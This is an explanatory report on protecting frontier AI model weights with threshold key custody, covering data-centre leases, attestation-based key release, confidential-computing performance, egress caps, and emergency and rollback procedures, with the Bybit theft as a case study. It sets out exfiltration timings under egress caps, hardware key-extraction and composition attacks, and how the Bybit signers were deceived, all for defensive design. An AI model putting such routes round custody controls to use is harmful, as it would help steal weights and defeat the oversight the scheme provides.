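The key service's records can settle many of these disputes. If a job read the parent's weights and wrote out a model of the same size, the result is a merged or fine-tuned copy, whatever its name. Judgements about capability are easier to manipulate, because a team can pick tests on which its model does badly. People who don't need the variant should choose and run the tests, and a quorum should approve any move to weaker custody. The keyholders can decide these requests in monthly batches, since the team can keep using the variant under its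 existing protection while it waits. Any later fine-tuning should cancel the approval, because more training may make the model more capable.

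## Copies in data centres

The keyholders cannot approve every server that loads a model, because the example lab has 6,000 live copies and some of them are always restarting. They can instead approve a *lease*, which is advance permission for one site to open one model until a set date. While the lease lasts, software checks signed evidence from each server's chips before allowing that server to open the model.

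### From the vault to a live copy

Suppose the lab wants to run its main model at site 3 for 30 days. The steps could be:

1. Three of the five keyholders sign the lease. It covers the model file, the site, the approved serving software, the maximum number of live copies and the end date.
2. The keyholders' computers unwrap the file's data key and send it, encrypted, to a key service at site 3. The encrypted weights are already in the site's storage.
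3. A server starts up and asks the key service for the data key. The service replies with a random number that works only once.
4. The server's processor and AI chips produce an attestation. This signed report contains the random number, a fingerprint of the running software and a temporary public key that the server has just made.
5. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the chipmakers, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and that the lease allows this software. It then encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
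6. The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads them onto its AI chips over an encrypted link.
7. The server renews its permission at regular intervals. When the lease ends, it stops answering prompts and erases the weights and the data key.

The random number stops a thief from reusing an old report from a genuine server. The temporary public key stops a machine that forwards another server's report from reading the data key that comes back.

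Steps 3 to 5 follow a design that Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, explained in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026). Siddique warns that a matching fingerprint shows only which software is running. If the lab approves software that can export weights, a server running it will pass the check and can still export them.

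The lab should give each site its own encrypted file and data key. If site 3's key leaks, it cannot decrypt the files at the other nine sites. Deleting site 3's key when the lease ends also makes every cached file there unreadable. Each model needs ten encrypted files, totalling 20 TB, which the lab can prepare in a single opening.

From step 2 onward, the key service at site 3 holds the whole data key and releases it without further approval. For 30 days, an administrator who controls that service could send the key to an unapproved machine. The lab can remove this weak point by using threshold decryption throughout the lease. Each keyholder would run a computer that checks every server's report against the lease and answers automatically, and a server would need answers from three of the five. Threshold decryption can handle thousands of requests per second, so it is fast enough. But a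 site can't start any servers if it loses contact with three of the five computers.

### Why the quorum approves sites and not servers

A keyholder can judge whether a model should run at a particular site, with which software and for how long. A keyholder asked to approve one server among thousands can rely only on the signed report, which software checks faster and more reliably than a person.

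Three models at ten sites need 30 leases, which cover all 6,000 live copies. Approving servers one at a time would take far more work. With 64 chips in each serving group and eight in each server, the lab would have 48,000 servers. If they failed as often as those in the 32,000-chip Meta job described earlier, about 110 would need restarting every day. If the lab also switched off a third of its serving groups each night, it would have to start another 16,000 servers every morning.

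Each lease should cover one model at one site and limit the number of copies. If the keyholders signed a lease for any model at any site until further notice, they would have nothing left to decide.

### Restarts, extra capacity and expiry

A restarted server has to go through attestation again. Its processor encrypts memory with a temporary key that disappears at reboot, so the server loses the data key it was using. It then repeats steps 3 to 6 without human involvement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that machines in large systems start and stop all the time, so these systems need a way to manage long-lived secrets that different machines share.

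After a power cut at site 3, all 600 serving groups would request keys at once, and the key service would have to recover before any of them could start. If the power cut destroyed the site's only copy of the data keys, the site would stay down until a quorum acted. Keeping the keys in two tamper-resistant modules with separate power supplies would reduce that risk.

The renewal interval determines how quickly the lab can shut a site down and how long the site can run without its key service. With hourly renewal, a site stops within an hour of the lab cancelling its lease, but it also stops if the key service is down for an hour. Daily renewal lets the site run through longer outages, but also for up to a day after a cancellation. A few hours seems reasonable for the lab's own buildings, with a shorter interval elsewhere.

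When demand rises, the site can start more servers up to the limit in the lease. If the limit is 250 copies and the site normally runs 200, it can grow by a quarter without further approval. The key service can count the running copies because each one has to renew. A larger increase or a new type of chip requires a new lease.

Updates to serving software are more awkward because they are frequent and each one changes the software's fingerprint. As with training code, a second engineer can approve routine updates under rules that the quorum has approved.

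If the lab forgets when a lease ends, a whole site could go offline. It can stagger its 30 leases so that they don't all expire together, and ask for renewals a couple of weeks early. The server should check expiry against the key service's clock, because whoever runs the machine might set the server's own clock back to extend the lease.

It is also hard to confirm that a server has erased the weights. Siddique notes that a program can record that it has wiped its key while the key is still in memory. Forcing a restart at the end of the lease would give the lab more confidence.

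### The Weight Custody Manifest

The closest published design to a lease is OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a signed file that identifies a model and lists the software and hardware allowed to open it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a software kit and 91 test cases. It is meant for labs whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, including clouds that keep everything within one country. On such infrastructure, a contract alone can't prevent the weights from being copied.

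The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest's rules. Each server must keep renewing its permission, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe its key. The design does not require a quorum, but a lab could probably add one by having three of its five keyholders sign in the builder's place and by splitting the key that the custodian's service holds.

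In OPAQUE's public demonstration, Siddique ran an example in which the key service released a key to approved software and withheld it when the software's fingerprint changed. The example used made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no model weights or protected hardware. Pogorelec notes that the public version also runs the key service and the server inside one ordinary program. All 91 tests pass, but they use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips.

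OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the exchange works on real hardware, but it doesn't show how the system would behave with a frontier model on thousands of chips.

### What confidential computing costs

Steps 4 to 7 rely on *confidential computing*, which runs a program in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. An administrator can read the weights from an ordinary server's memory, but a confidential server's processor encrypts its memory with a key that the administrator never has. Data also stays encrypted on the links between the processor and the AI chips, and between chips. The chips still calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the hardware has to block outside attempts to read them.

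In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how confidential computing affects speed by running the same work with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They did not test its security. Both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

| Work | Chips | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, with modified software | 1 | Under 1% |
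| Serving, with standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, 2,048-token answers | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Same model and answer length | 8 | About 3% |
| Same model, 256-token answers | 8 | About 14% |
| Training | 8 | 10–13% |

The large loss with standard software comes from how it copies each new token back to the processor. Normally the chip starts on the next token while that copy is still in progress. With the protection on, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the chip sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the delay.

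When a model runs on several chips, most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between them. The slowdown is greatest while the model reads the prompt, so it adds less time per token when the answer is long. On four chips, where there was less traffic to encrypt, the model ran at 94% of its eight-chip speed.

For the example lab, which would run 384,000 chips, a 3% loss is like switching off about 11,500 of them, and a 35% loss would be like switching off about 134,000. A lab that turned the protection on without changing its software might reasonably conclude that it lost too much computing capacity.

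Encryption also slows loading. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second into each chip in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with about 52 without the protection. In a 64-chip serving group, each chip receives about 31 GB of the example lab's model, which takes three to nine seconds at the slower rates. Fetching the 2 TB file from the site's storage takes nearly three minutes over a 100-gigabit connection, so the extra delay adds little to startup time. It matters more at sites that repeatedly swap models on the same chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found swapping was faster without the protection.

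The example lab's 2 TB model needs at least two servers, because the eight B200 chips in a server have only about 1.5 TB of usable memory between them. With the protection on, chips can't send data straight to the network, so traffic between servers has to take a slower route through each server's processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. They expect a new hardware standard, TDISP, to restore the direct route, but their equipment didn't support it yet. A 1 TB compressed version of the model would fit on one server and avoid the problem.

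The effect on training could be larger. If the 10 to 13% loss held throughout training, the example lab's 90-day run would take roughly 100 days. But that figure comes from one eight-chip server, and a cluster of ten thousand chips could lose more speed because it also sends a great deal of data between servers. Engineers would also lose some of their usual tools for finding slow code, because the protection disables detailed timing measurements that could leak information.

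### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks on confidential-computing hardware showing that someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract secrets that its software could never reveal.

The most worrying secrets for threshold custody are the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is authorized or an attacker has extracted it from the hardware. A thief with such a key could use an ordinary computer to sign a report describing an approved server, and receive the data key. The quorum would have approved the lease properly, and the key service's log would show a normal opening.

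Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so chipmakers mostly don't promise to stop them. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, rely on the server's processor to keep their memory isolated. An attacker might therefore reach the weights by breaking the processor's protection, without attacking the AI chips.

Some precautions limit the damage. The lease can list individual chips by their built-in identities, so that a key stolen from a chip elsewhere is useless. The key service can accept requests only over the site's internal network and raise an alarm if the same chip appears in two places. It can also compare the number of openings with the number of racks in use. These precautions don't stop someone who attacks a listed chip and stays inside the building, so the building needs guarding too.

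Software can also misuse a genuine chip. Thiergart and colleagues describe *composition attacks*, in which a series of individually approved operations copies the weights out. They say current chips have no way to prevent this. One possible remedy is firmware that runs operations only in an approved order, as in the research design Ascend-CC. Another is to combine the operations into larger blocks that the lab has checked as a whole. This doesn't depend on the chipmaker, but it makes the software more complex.

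### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft assumes that chip security may fail, so it keeps the chips inside weight enclaves, which are isolated single-building systems. Enclaves at different sites would have no network connection to each other. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave each one, and larger transfers would use encrypted drives.

The physical rules address the attacks on chips. At least two custodians must be present at all times in the areas that house the enclaves, and anyone else needs a constant escort. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and the draft bans wireless devices and cameras. One insider would therefore struggle to get an hour alone with a server, but two custodians working together could still get that time.

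Encrypted drives work well with threshold custody because a courier who steals one cannot read the weights without the data key. Shipping them is also faster than it sounds, since a 2 TB drive that arrives in 12 hours moves data at an average of 46 MB per second.

Drives are much less convenient for training, which needs constant exchanges. The example lab's reinforcement learning sends about 40 GB every five minutes, or 133 MB per second. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they ask for evidence either way. Better encryption would not be enough, because a connection fast enough for the example lab's updates could carry the whole 2 TB model in about four hours. The lab would also have to be sure that the data could go only to another enclave.

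As written, the draft doesn't allow a lab to serve the public from a weight enclave, because the enclaves belong to a wider network with no outside connections or publicly accessible systems. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a lab close to automating its own research, whose best model might be worth more used internally than sold to customers. The example lab could keep such a model in an enclave, but its 6,000 live copies for customers would need a less strict arrangement.

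### Limiting what can leave

A looser arrangement can still include the enclave's most distinctive feature, the *egress cap*, a hard limit on how fast data can leave. The cap works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Thiergart and colleagues let each lab set the limit according to the size of its models. If the example lab chose 1 MB per second, its 2 TB model would take 2 million seconds to leave, giving the security team about 23 days to notice.

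| What a thief takes | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | 32 bytes | Instant |
| Adapter | 20 GB | 5.6 hours |
| Compressed model | 1 TB | 12 days |
| Served model | 2 TB | 23 days |
| Full training state | 24 TB | 278 days |

The 23-day figure is for a thief who takes the uncompressed model from one site. Compressing it first cuts the time to 12 days. If ten sites each have a 1 MB cap, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the uncompressed model from each and finish in just over two days. The lab therefore needs to count outgoing data across all sites as well as limit it at each one.

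The lab should keep encrypted copies of the model behind the same cap on outbound data as readable ones, or on drives that it tracks. If an encrypted copy is in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can download it freely and needs to get only the 32-byte data key past the cap.

Customers' answers must also fit under the cap. Site 3 runs 600 serving groups. If each produced 2,500 tokens per second, about what Asad and Grunseid measured for their 229-billion-parameter model on eight chips, the site would send out 1.5 million tokens per second. That is 6 MB per second at roughly 4 bytes of text per token. With a cap at that level, the 2 TB model could be copied out in less than four days.

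A lab can lower the cap by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave. If reasoning made up three-quarters of the tokens, the cap at site 3 could be 1.5 MB per second, and the theft would take 15 days.

A thief also can't use the whole cap without crowding out customers, who would soon complain. Taking 5% of a 6 MB cap would be less noticeable, but the theft would last 77 days. Images and video are a bigger problem because they are much larger than text. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs, and that a lab otherwise needs other controls.

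When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest theft. The company didn't publish its limits, but it expects eventually to make them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed. It also found that imposing limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which a lab would need to know before setting a cap.

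### Clouds the lab does not own

A lab that rents its chips depends on a cloud company for the building, the network and much of the staff. People disagree about whether cloud staff count as insiders, but someone who works in the building has the physical access that the attacks on chips require.

Gekker and colleagues present confidential computing as a way for a lab to run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. They report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the systems that serve the labs' models. The same approach could also work on a customer's own premises. Lahiri (2026), writing for Microsoft in *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, says organizations need new ways to verify such systems before releasing models or passwords to them.

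Attestation provides less assurance when the cloud company also makes the chips. If a lab runs Nvidia chips in Amazon's buildings, faking an attestation report would normally require Nvidia's help or a stolen signing key. But Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips. A lab that rents such chips from their maker could be relying on one company for both the building and the proof of what is running inside it, and the lab's keyholders can't check whether that company is trustworthy.

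The lab should at least avoid giving the cloud company control of the data key. If the cloud company ran the key service, its administrators might be able to release the key regardless of the lease's terms. With automatic threshold decryption, the company could run one of the five keyholder computers. It couldn't open a model alone, and the other four could still open one without it.

Using several clouds also takes more engineering work. Gekker and colleagues say the field has no common standard for attestation across different kinds of protected hardware. A lab that runs its model on three families of chips might therefore need three sets of checks in its key service, and a mistake in any one could let an unapproved machine in. Egress caps are also harder to impose, because the cloud company controls the network equipment that would enforce them.

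The lab can compensate with stricter leases for rented sites. It might renew them weekly instead of monthly, allow fewer copies and list every approved chip. These measures would limit how long a compromised site could keep receiving keys, but they wouldn't recover weights already copied.

### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious defence against physical attacks, the *secure weight module*. It would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant box, with a narrow interface for prompts and answers. Confidential computing on ordinary chips relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, so there would be far fewer ways to attack it.

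Such a module would make threshold custody much stronger. At present, a quorum decides which machine may decrypt the weights and then depends on that machine to keep them private. With a module, the quorum would decide which sealed module receives the weights, and the module would have no command for releasing them. Gekker and colleagues say that developers need to settle early who creates, holds and replaces the module's keys. With current confidential-computing hardware, the chipmaker does this by default. If one company held the module's master keys, the lab would again have to trust a single party.

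Gekker and colleagues give a performance loss of under 10% as an example target, which Asad and Grunseid's best serving results meet but their training results do not. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. They think the complete module is likely several years away from production, because it also needs a new kind of AI chip.

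Even a perfect module would send out answers, and a thief could train another model to imitate them. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less information with each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

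## Approving releases and emergencies

A lease lets one decision cover hundreds of live copies, but each new model needs new leases, and some decisions can't wait for a scheduled meeting. A quorum can keep up only if there are few enough requests for three people to read and those people answer quickly when something breaks.

### How often labs release models

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 16 models launched on 13 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026, an average of one launch date every 23 days. The shortest gap was six days, between Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Customers could use Opus 5.5 on its launch day through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lab that launches this way needs its leases for several companies' data centres ready at once.

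Not counting image, voice and specialist models, OpenAI released GPT models on nine dates between 5 March and 17 November, or about once a month. The dates are from OpenAI's *Changelog*, except the last, which is from endoflife.date's volunteer-maintained table, *OpenAI API models*. In the eight days from 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two image models, and opened a voice model to all its API customers. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on 19 May, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. By 3 December, Google's developer notes referred to Gemini 4, according to the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

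Labs also keep old models running. Anthropic had roughly 18 models on offer in early November, counting the launches in its notes minus the retirements. That is six times as many as the example lab's three. Retired models may also need opening, because Anthropic lets researchers apply to keep using some of them, including Claude Opus 3.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Some changes reach customers without a new model name. For developers, OpenAI's name *chat-latest* always points to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the model behind this name, or behind the similar names it replaced, six times between 10 February and 7 October. The company listed each change, but developers who didn't read the list would notice only that the answers were different.

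Keyholders need to know whether the weights changed. Here are five of OpenAI's changes from 2026, with the approval each would need at a lab that uses leases:

| Change | New weights? | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | Yes | A quorum |
| New model behind *chat-latest*, 7 October | Almost certainly | A quorum |
| Fix for an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol, 25 September | Unclear | A quorum, if the weight file changed |
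| Serving software made about 40% faster, 3 February | No | A second engineer, under rules the quorum has approved |
| Shorter default thinking time for GPT-5.2, 3 February | No | Product staff |

Product names are a poor guide to which row applies, because a new name can come with old weights. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. A lease should therefore identify a model by the fingerprint of its file.

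### The approval workload

If each of the example lab's 6,000 live copies reloads once a day, and three keyholders each spend two minutes on every request, approvals would take 600 person-hours a day, or 200 hours per keyholder.

If the lab uses 30 weekly leases instead, the three keyholders together spend 3 hours a week, or one hour each. At a lab with 18 models, weekly leases at ten sites would take 18 hours of the keyholders' combined time a week. That lab could use monthly leases for its older models and weekly leases for its best.

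Two minutes is enough to renew a lease when nothing has changed, but not to judge a new model. Suppose each keyholder spends two hours on every launch and half an hour on every change under an unchanged name. At Anthropic's pace of about 16 launch dates a year and OpenAI's pace of about eight unnamed changes, the yearly load would be:

| Task | Person-hours a year |
|---|---|
| 30 weekly renewals | 156 |
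| 16 launches | 96 |
| 8 changes under an unchanged name | 12 |
| Total | 264 |

The total is less than half of what approving every copy would take in one day.

Labs also usually plan launches well ahead, so the keyholders can meet once a week and sign all ten leases for a new model in one sitting. One lease can start at once and the other nine two days later, unless a keyholder objects in the meantime. This gives the lab a trial at one site without a second meeting.

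### How long a quorum takes to form

Approvals are harder to schedule in an emergency. If a fault leaves site 3 waiting 15 minutes for a quorum, its 600 serving groups, with 64 chips each, lose a total of 9,600 chip-hours.

If each keyholder independently has a 70% chance of answering within 15 minutes, a 3-of-5 scheme has an 84% chance of reaching a quorum in that time. About one urgent request in six would wait longer. The 84% is the sum of the chances that exactly three people answer (31%), exactly four (36%), and all five (17%). The first of these is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², because there are ten possible trios.

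The table also shows what happens at night, if the chance that each keyholder answers falls to 30%.

| Scheme | Quorum within 15 minutes, by day | Quorum within 15 minutes, at night |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4-of-7 | 87% | 13% |
| 5-of-9 | 90% | 10% |
| 3-of-7 | 97% | 35% |

A 5-of-9 scheme is faster than a 3-of-5 scheme by day but slower at night, because when the quorum is a bare majority, adding keyholders speeds approval only if each one is more likely than not to answer. The 5-of-9 scheme also forces a thief to corrupt five people instead of three. A 3-of-7 scheme is faster than 3-of-5 at any hour, but it gives a thief 35 groups of three to choose from instead of ten.

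The calculation assumes keyholders miss calls independently, which is optimistic. They may live in one time zone or attend the same company dinner, and a network failure that causes the emergency may also block calls for help. Spreading keyholders across time zones reduces the first problem. Putting all five on call helps more, because if each answered 95% of the time, a 3-of-5 quorum would form within 15 minutes 99.9% of the time. But being on call is a lot to ask of five people who probably have other jobs, so it is better to design a scheme that seldom needs a quorum quickly.

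### What an approver has to see

A quick approval is worth little if the keyholder can't tell what it permits. Four pieces of information matter most:

| Information | What it tells the keyholder | A trick it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Exactly which file will open | Someone has put an unrestricted version under the released model's name |
| Lineage | Which models and training jobs produced the file | Someone has labelled a merged copy of the best model "experimental" |
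| Evaluation results | What the model can do and what it refuses | The results come from a different, weaker snapshot |
| Destination | The site, software, number of copies and end date | The lease allows software that can export weights |

The four have to be linked. If the evaluation team signs its results together with the fingerprint of the file it tested, nobody can attach a good report to a different file. Otherwise, a keyholder could read a careful safety report and then approve an untested model.

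### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large store of ether in a wallet that required several people to approve every payment. On 21 February 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between company accounts. Half an hour later the chief financial officer called Zhou to say all the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. North Korean hackers had taken about $1.46 billion. The transaction carried valid signatures from three of the wallet's six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025).

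The hackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys. They got into a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, the company whose web page Bybit used to prepare and approve payments, and altered the page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the altered code what it did:

1. It checked whether the person using the page was one of Bybit's signers. For everybody else the page worked normally.
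2. When a Bybit signer approved a payment, the code swapped in a different instruction and sent that to the signer's wallet to sign.
3. After the signer had signed, the code put the original payment details back, so the next signer probably saw an ordinary transfer too.

The instruction the executives signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one written by the hackers, who could then empty the wallet without more signatures.

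A careful signer might have missed the swap even on a separate device. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the hack to both the altered page and "blind signing", in which the signing device can't display a transaction in readable form. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a wallet would have shown, mostly long strings of code. The most important difference was one field that held a 1 instead of a 0, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 there a month earlier.

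Bybit's loss may no longer be the largest of its kind. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites a preliminary announcement in which Binance, another exchange, estimated that it lost $6.3 billion in October 2026. Binance had found no evidence that anyone had leaked its wallets' private keys. According to *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026), it reported that the attackers had reached its signing systems from outside the normal withdrawal process.

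The same attack would work on a lab whose keyholders all approve leases through one web page. The page could show "main model, site 3, 30 days" while the file they signed named the version without safety training, or a site the thief controls. The log would show three genuine approvals. Raising the threshold from three to five would not help, because all five would read the same false page.

### Tying an approval to one request

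Syed and colleagues propose that at least one member of every possible quorum should check the request independently of the system that prepared it. The approval should cover the exact bytes of the transaction, expire, and work only once. Similarly, under European payment law, the code that confirms a payment becomes invalid if the amount or the recipient changes.

At the example lab, approving a lease could work like this:

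1. Each keyholder's device receives the lease itself and writes a plain-language summary from the bytes that the keyholder will sign.
2. The device compares the file's fingerprint with the one the evaluation team signed, which it fetches over a separate connection.
3. It compares the lease with the last one the keyholder approved for that site, and highlights the differences, such as "copies: 200 to 250".
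4. If it finds anything it can't interpret, it refuses to sign.
5. The signature covers the file, site, software, number of copies, dates and a number that the key service accepts only once.

The third step makes a two-minute renewal reasonable, because a keyholder who sees "no changes" on 29 leases can spend most of the hour on the thirtieth.

The format should also be able to express only leases. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit used a wallet with far more functions than it needed, and that a simpler one could have shown signers readable messages. They add that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have stopped the theft. A lab's policies could, for example, forbid opening a version without safety training at a customer-facing site. Replacing a keyholder, changing the threshold or installing a new public key should need a separate process, with a day's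 delay and a notice to every keyholder. Bybit's executives in effect changed who controlled the wallet while believing they were making a payment.

Limits that don't depend on approval are also useful. Syed and colleagues built a small prototype and deliberately compromised the part that certifies what customers want. Malicious requests then passed, but a separate limit still capped total spending. They tested a simplified model on one computer with invented records, so the result is better evidence for the logic than for how any real system would perform. The equivalent in a custody scheme is a fixed maximum number of live copies per site, with a separate service counting them.

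Keyholders can still approve requests out of habit. A lab can measure this by occasionally sending a faulty request that points to a harmless test file. If each keyholder misses one fault in five, and they check independently, all three miss the same fault less than 1% of the time. If two of them assume that the third has checked, the rate rises to one in five.

### The internet's root-key ceremonies

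The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, depends on a short master list called the root. Since 2010, ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the system, has protected the list with a master signing key under threshold control. It keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at one site in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven keyholders from around the world, and using the devices requires three of them. Seven other people hold shares for restoring a backup, which requires five of them.

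The keyholders normally hold about four ceremonies a year. At each one, they use the master key to authorize the working keys for a coming three-month period. Verisign, the company that publishes the root list, then signs each new version with a working key, usually twice a day. One ceremony therefore covers about 180 publications, much as one lease covers many restarts.

ICANN planned a signing ceremony in California for 12 February 2020, but during maintenance the day before, staff couldn't open one of the safes holding the materials. A locksmith drilled it open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. The delay didn't affect internet users because the new signatures weren't needed until April.

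Two months later, during the pandemic, ICANN held a ceremony with very few people present. Keyholders sent in their physical keys and followed by video, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. This avoided further travel, but it gave on-site staff items that the scheme normally keeps apart.

The four-day delay was harmless because ICANN had more than six weeks to spare. If the example lab renewed its weekly leases one day before they expired, the same delay would take a site offline for three days. Renewing a couple of weeks early avoids this, but each site then always holds leases for future weeks, so the lab has to cancel those too when it cancels a site.

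Advance approval suits ICANN especially well because its keyholders authorize the same kind of action every time. A lab's keyholders can also approve renewals in advance, but they can't approve a model before anyone has tested it.

### Google's approvals and emergency access

Google uses approvals in daily engineering work, a practice its engineers call multi-party authorization in their 2020 book, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. An engineer must get a colleague's approval before taking a sensitive action, and the system logs the action and the approval. Like Anthropic's rule for copying weights, this is two-party authorization and doesn't split a key.

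The approvals support a wider Google policy called Zero Touch Prod, which requires every change to live systems to come from automation, from software that checks the change first, or through an audited emergency route. Google estimated that the policy could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it examined. Although Google was assessing its own policy, and the figure covers automation as well as approvals, it suggests that controls on staff can make a service more reliable.

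The book also warns that approvals can fail because colleagues feel social pressure to say yes or lack the context to judge a request. Approvers in a company also tend to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several, then make a request on one and approve it on another. Google addresses this by requiring a further approval from a different type of device, such as a phone. Keyholders at a lab should likewise not sign on laptops that the lab's own administrators control.

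Google's emergency route, *break-glass access*, lets an engineer bypass normal checks that would get in the way of fixing an outage. The book recommends restricting it to the team responsible for the service, monitoring every use, and testing it regularly so that it works when needed. In some cases Google allows it only from particular secured rooms.

### Breaking the glass on a weight vault

An emergency procedure that released any key to one engineer would bypass the threshold. The lab can avoid this by having the quorum sign a one-day, single-use extension along with each lease. If the lease is about to expire and nobody can reach a quorum, two on-call engineers activate the extension. It covers the same file, site, software and number of copies as the lease, so it can keep an approved model running but can't unlock a new one.

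Each use should alert all five keyholders, who review it the next day. The lab also needs to limit how many extensions it issues, because a site that needed one every week would in practice be running without a quorum. Syed and colleagues make a similar point about spending caps, which fail if an exchange keeps refilling a small account without independent approval.

Stopping a model should be easier than starting one. For example, any one keyholder could pause a site, but three would have to approve resuming it. An angry or blackmailed keyholder could then interrupt the service, so the lab could limit a single person's pause to one site for four hours and require a quorum for anything longer.

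A pause can also arrive while the key service is answering a server's request. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* handles the same problem in payments by recording pauses and final permissions to sign in one ordered record. If a lab recorded pauses and key releases this way, the server would get no key if the pause came first, and if the release came first, staff would know that the server has the key and could shut it down. Without a single order, two parts of the key service might have conflicting records of whether a server still has permission.

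### Rollbacks

A rollback replaces a new model with the previous one when something goes wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol also appeared quickly, and OpenAI fixed it three days after launch.

The example lab can keep the old model's leases open for two weeks after each launch, so that a rollback doesn't need a quorum while customers are already having trouble. The old encrypted file takes only 2 TB at each site, and a thief gains little from a second model that is slightly worse than the first. After two weeks, the lab closes the leases, and using the old model requires a quorum again.

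An insider could also use a rollback as an attack, by asking to restore an old version because it has a flaw that the new one fixes. The rollback lease should name one file, and the lab should be able to bar a faulty version permanently. Restoring the key service from a backup creates a similar risk, because the backup may contain leases that the lab has since cancelled. Syed and colleagues warn that restoring an old disk must not restore an old policy. The lab can number its policies in order, record the latest number in a tamper-resistant device, and configure the key service not to run with a lower-numbered policy.

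### Outages and fallback models

When a whole site fails, the quickest remedy is to send its customers' requests to other sites, so the leases must allow those sites to run extra copies. Each of the example lab's models needs 2,000 live copies in total. If every lease allows 250 copies, the lab can lose two of its ten sites and still run all 2,000 at the other eight without a new approval, provided it has spare chips there. A limit of 200 would leave no margin, so a quorum would have to approve more copies every time a site failed.

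A lab may have to withdraw a model after releasing it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days later. In such a case, a lab with weekly leases would have to decide whether to let them lapse and erase the keys, or keep renewing them for a model it isn't allowed to offer. Letting them lapse is safer, and approving 20 new leases for two models at ten sites once access is restored would take the keyholders only 2 person-hours.

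Customers need another model in the meantime. Labs already switch people between models for other reasons. OpenAI moves paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their usage limit, and Anthropic lets developers have a refused request rerun on a different model. A custody scheme can use the same methods if the fallback model already has a lease at every site. For the example lab, one smaller model at ten sites adds ten leases and one person-hour a week.

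The lab should choose a fallback model based on what might have gone wrong. If the new version has a bug, the lab can normally return to the previous one. But the previous version may share a dangerous ability that regulators or the lab's own testers have just discovered, in which case the lab has to use a weaker model. The keyholders should approve this order of substitution when they sign the leases, because on-call engineers will be under pressure to choose the most capable model that still runs.

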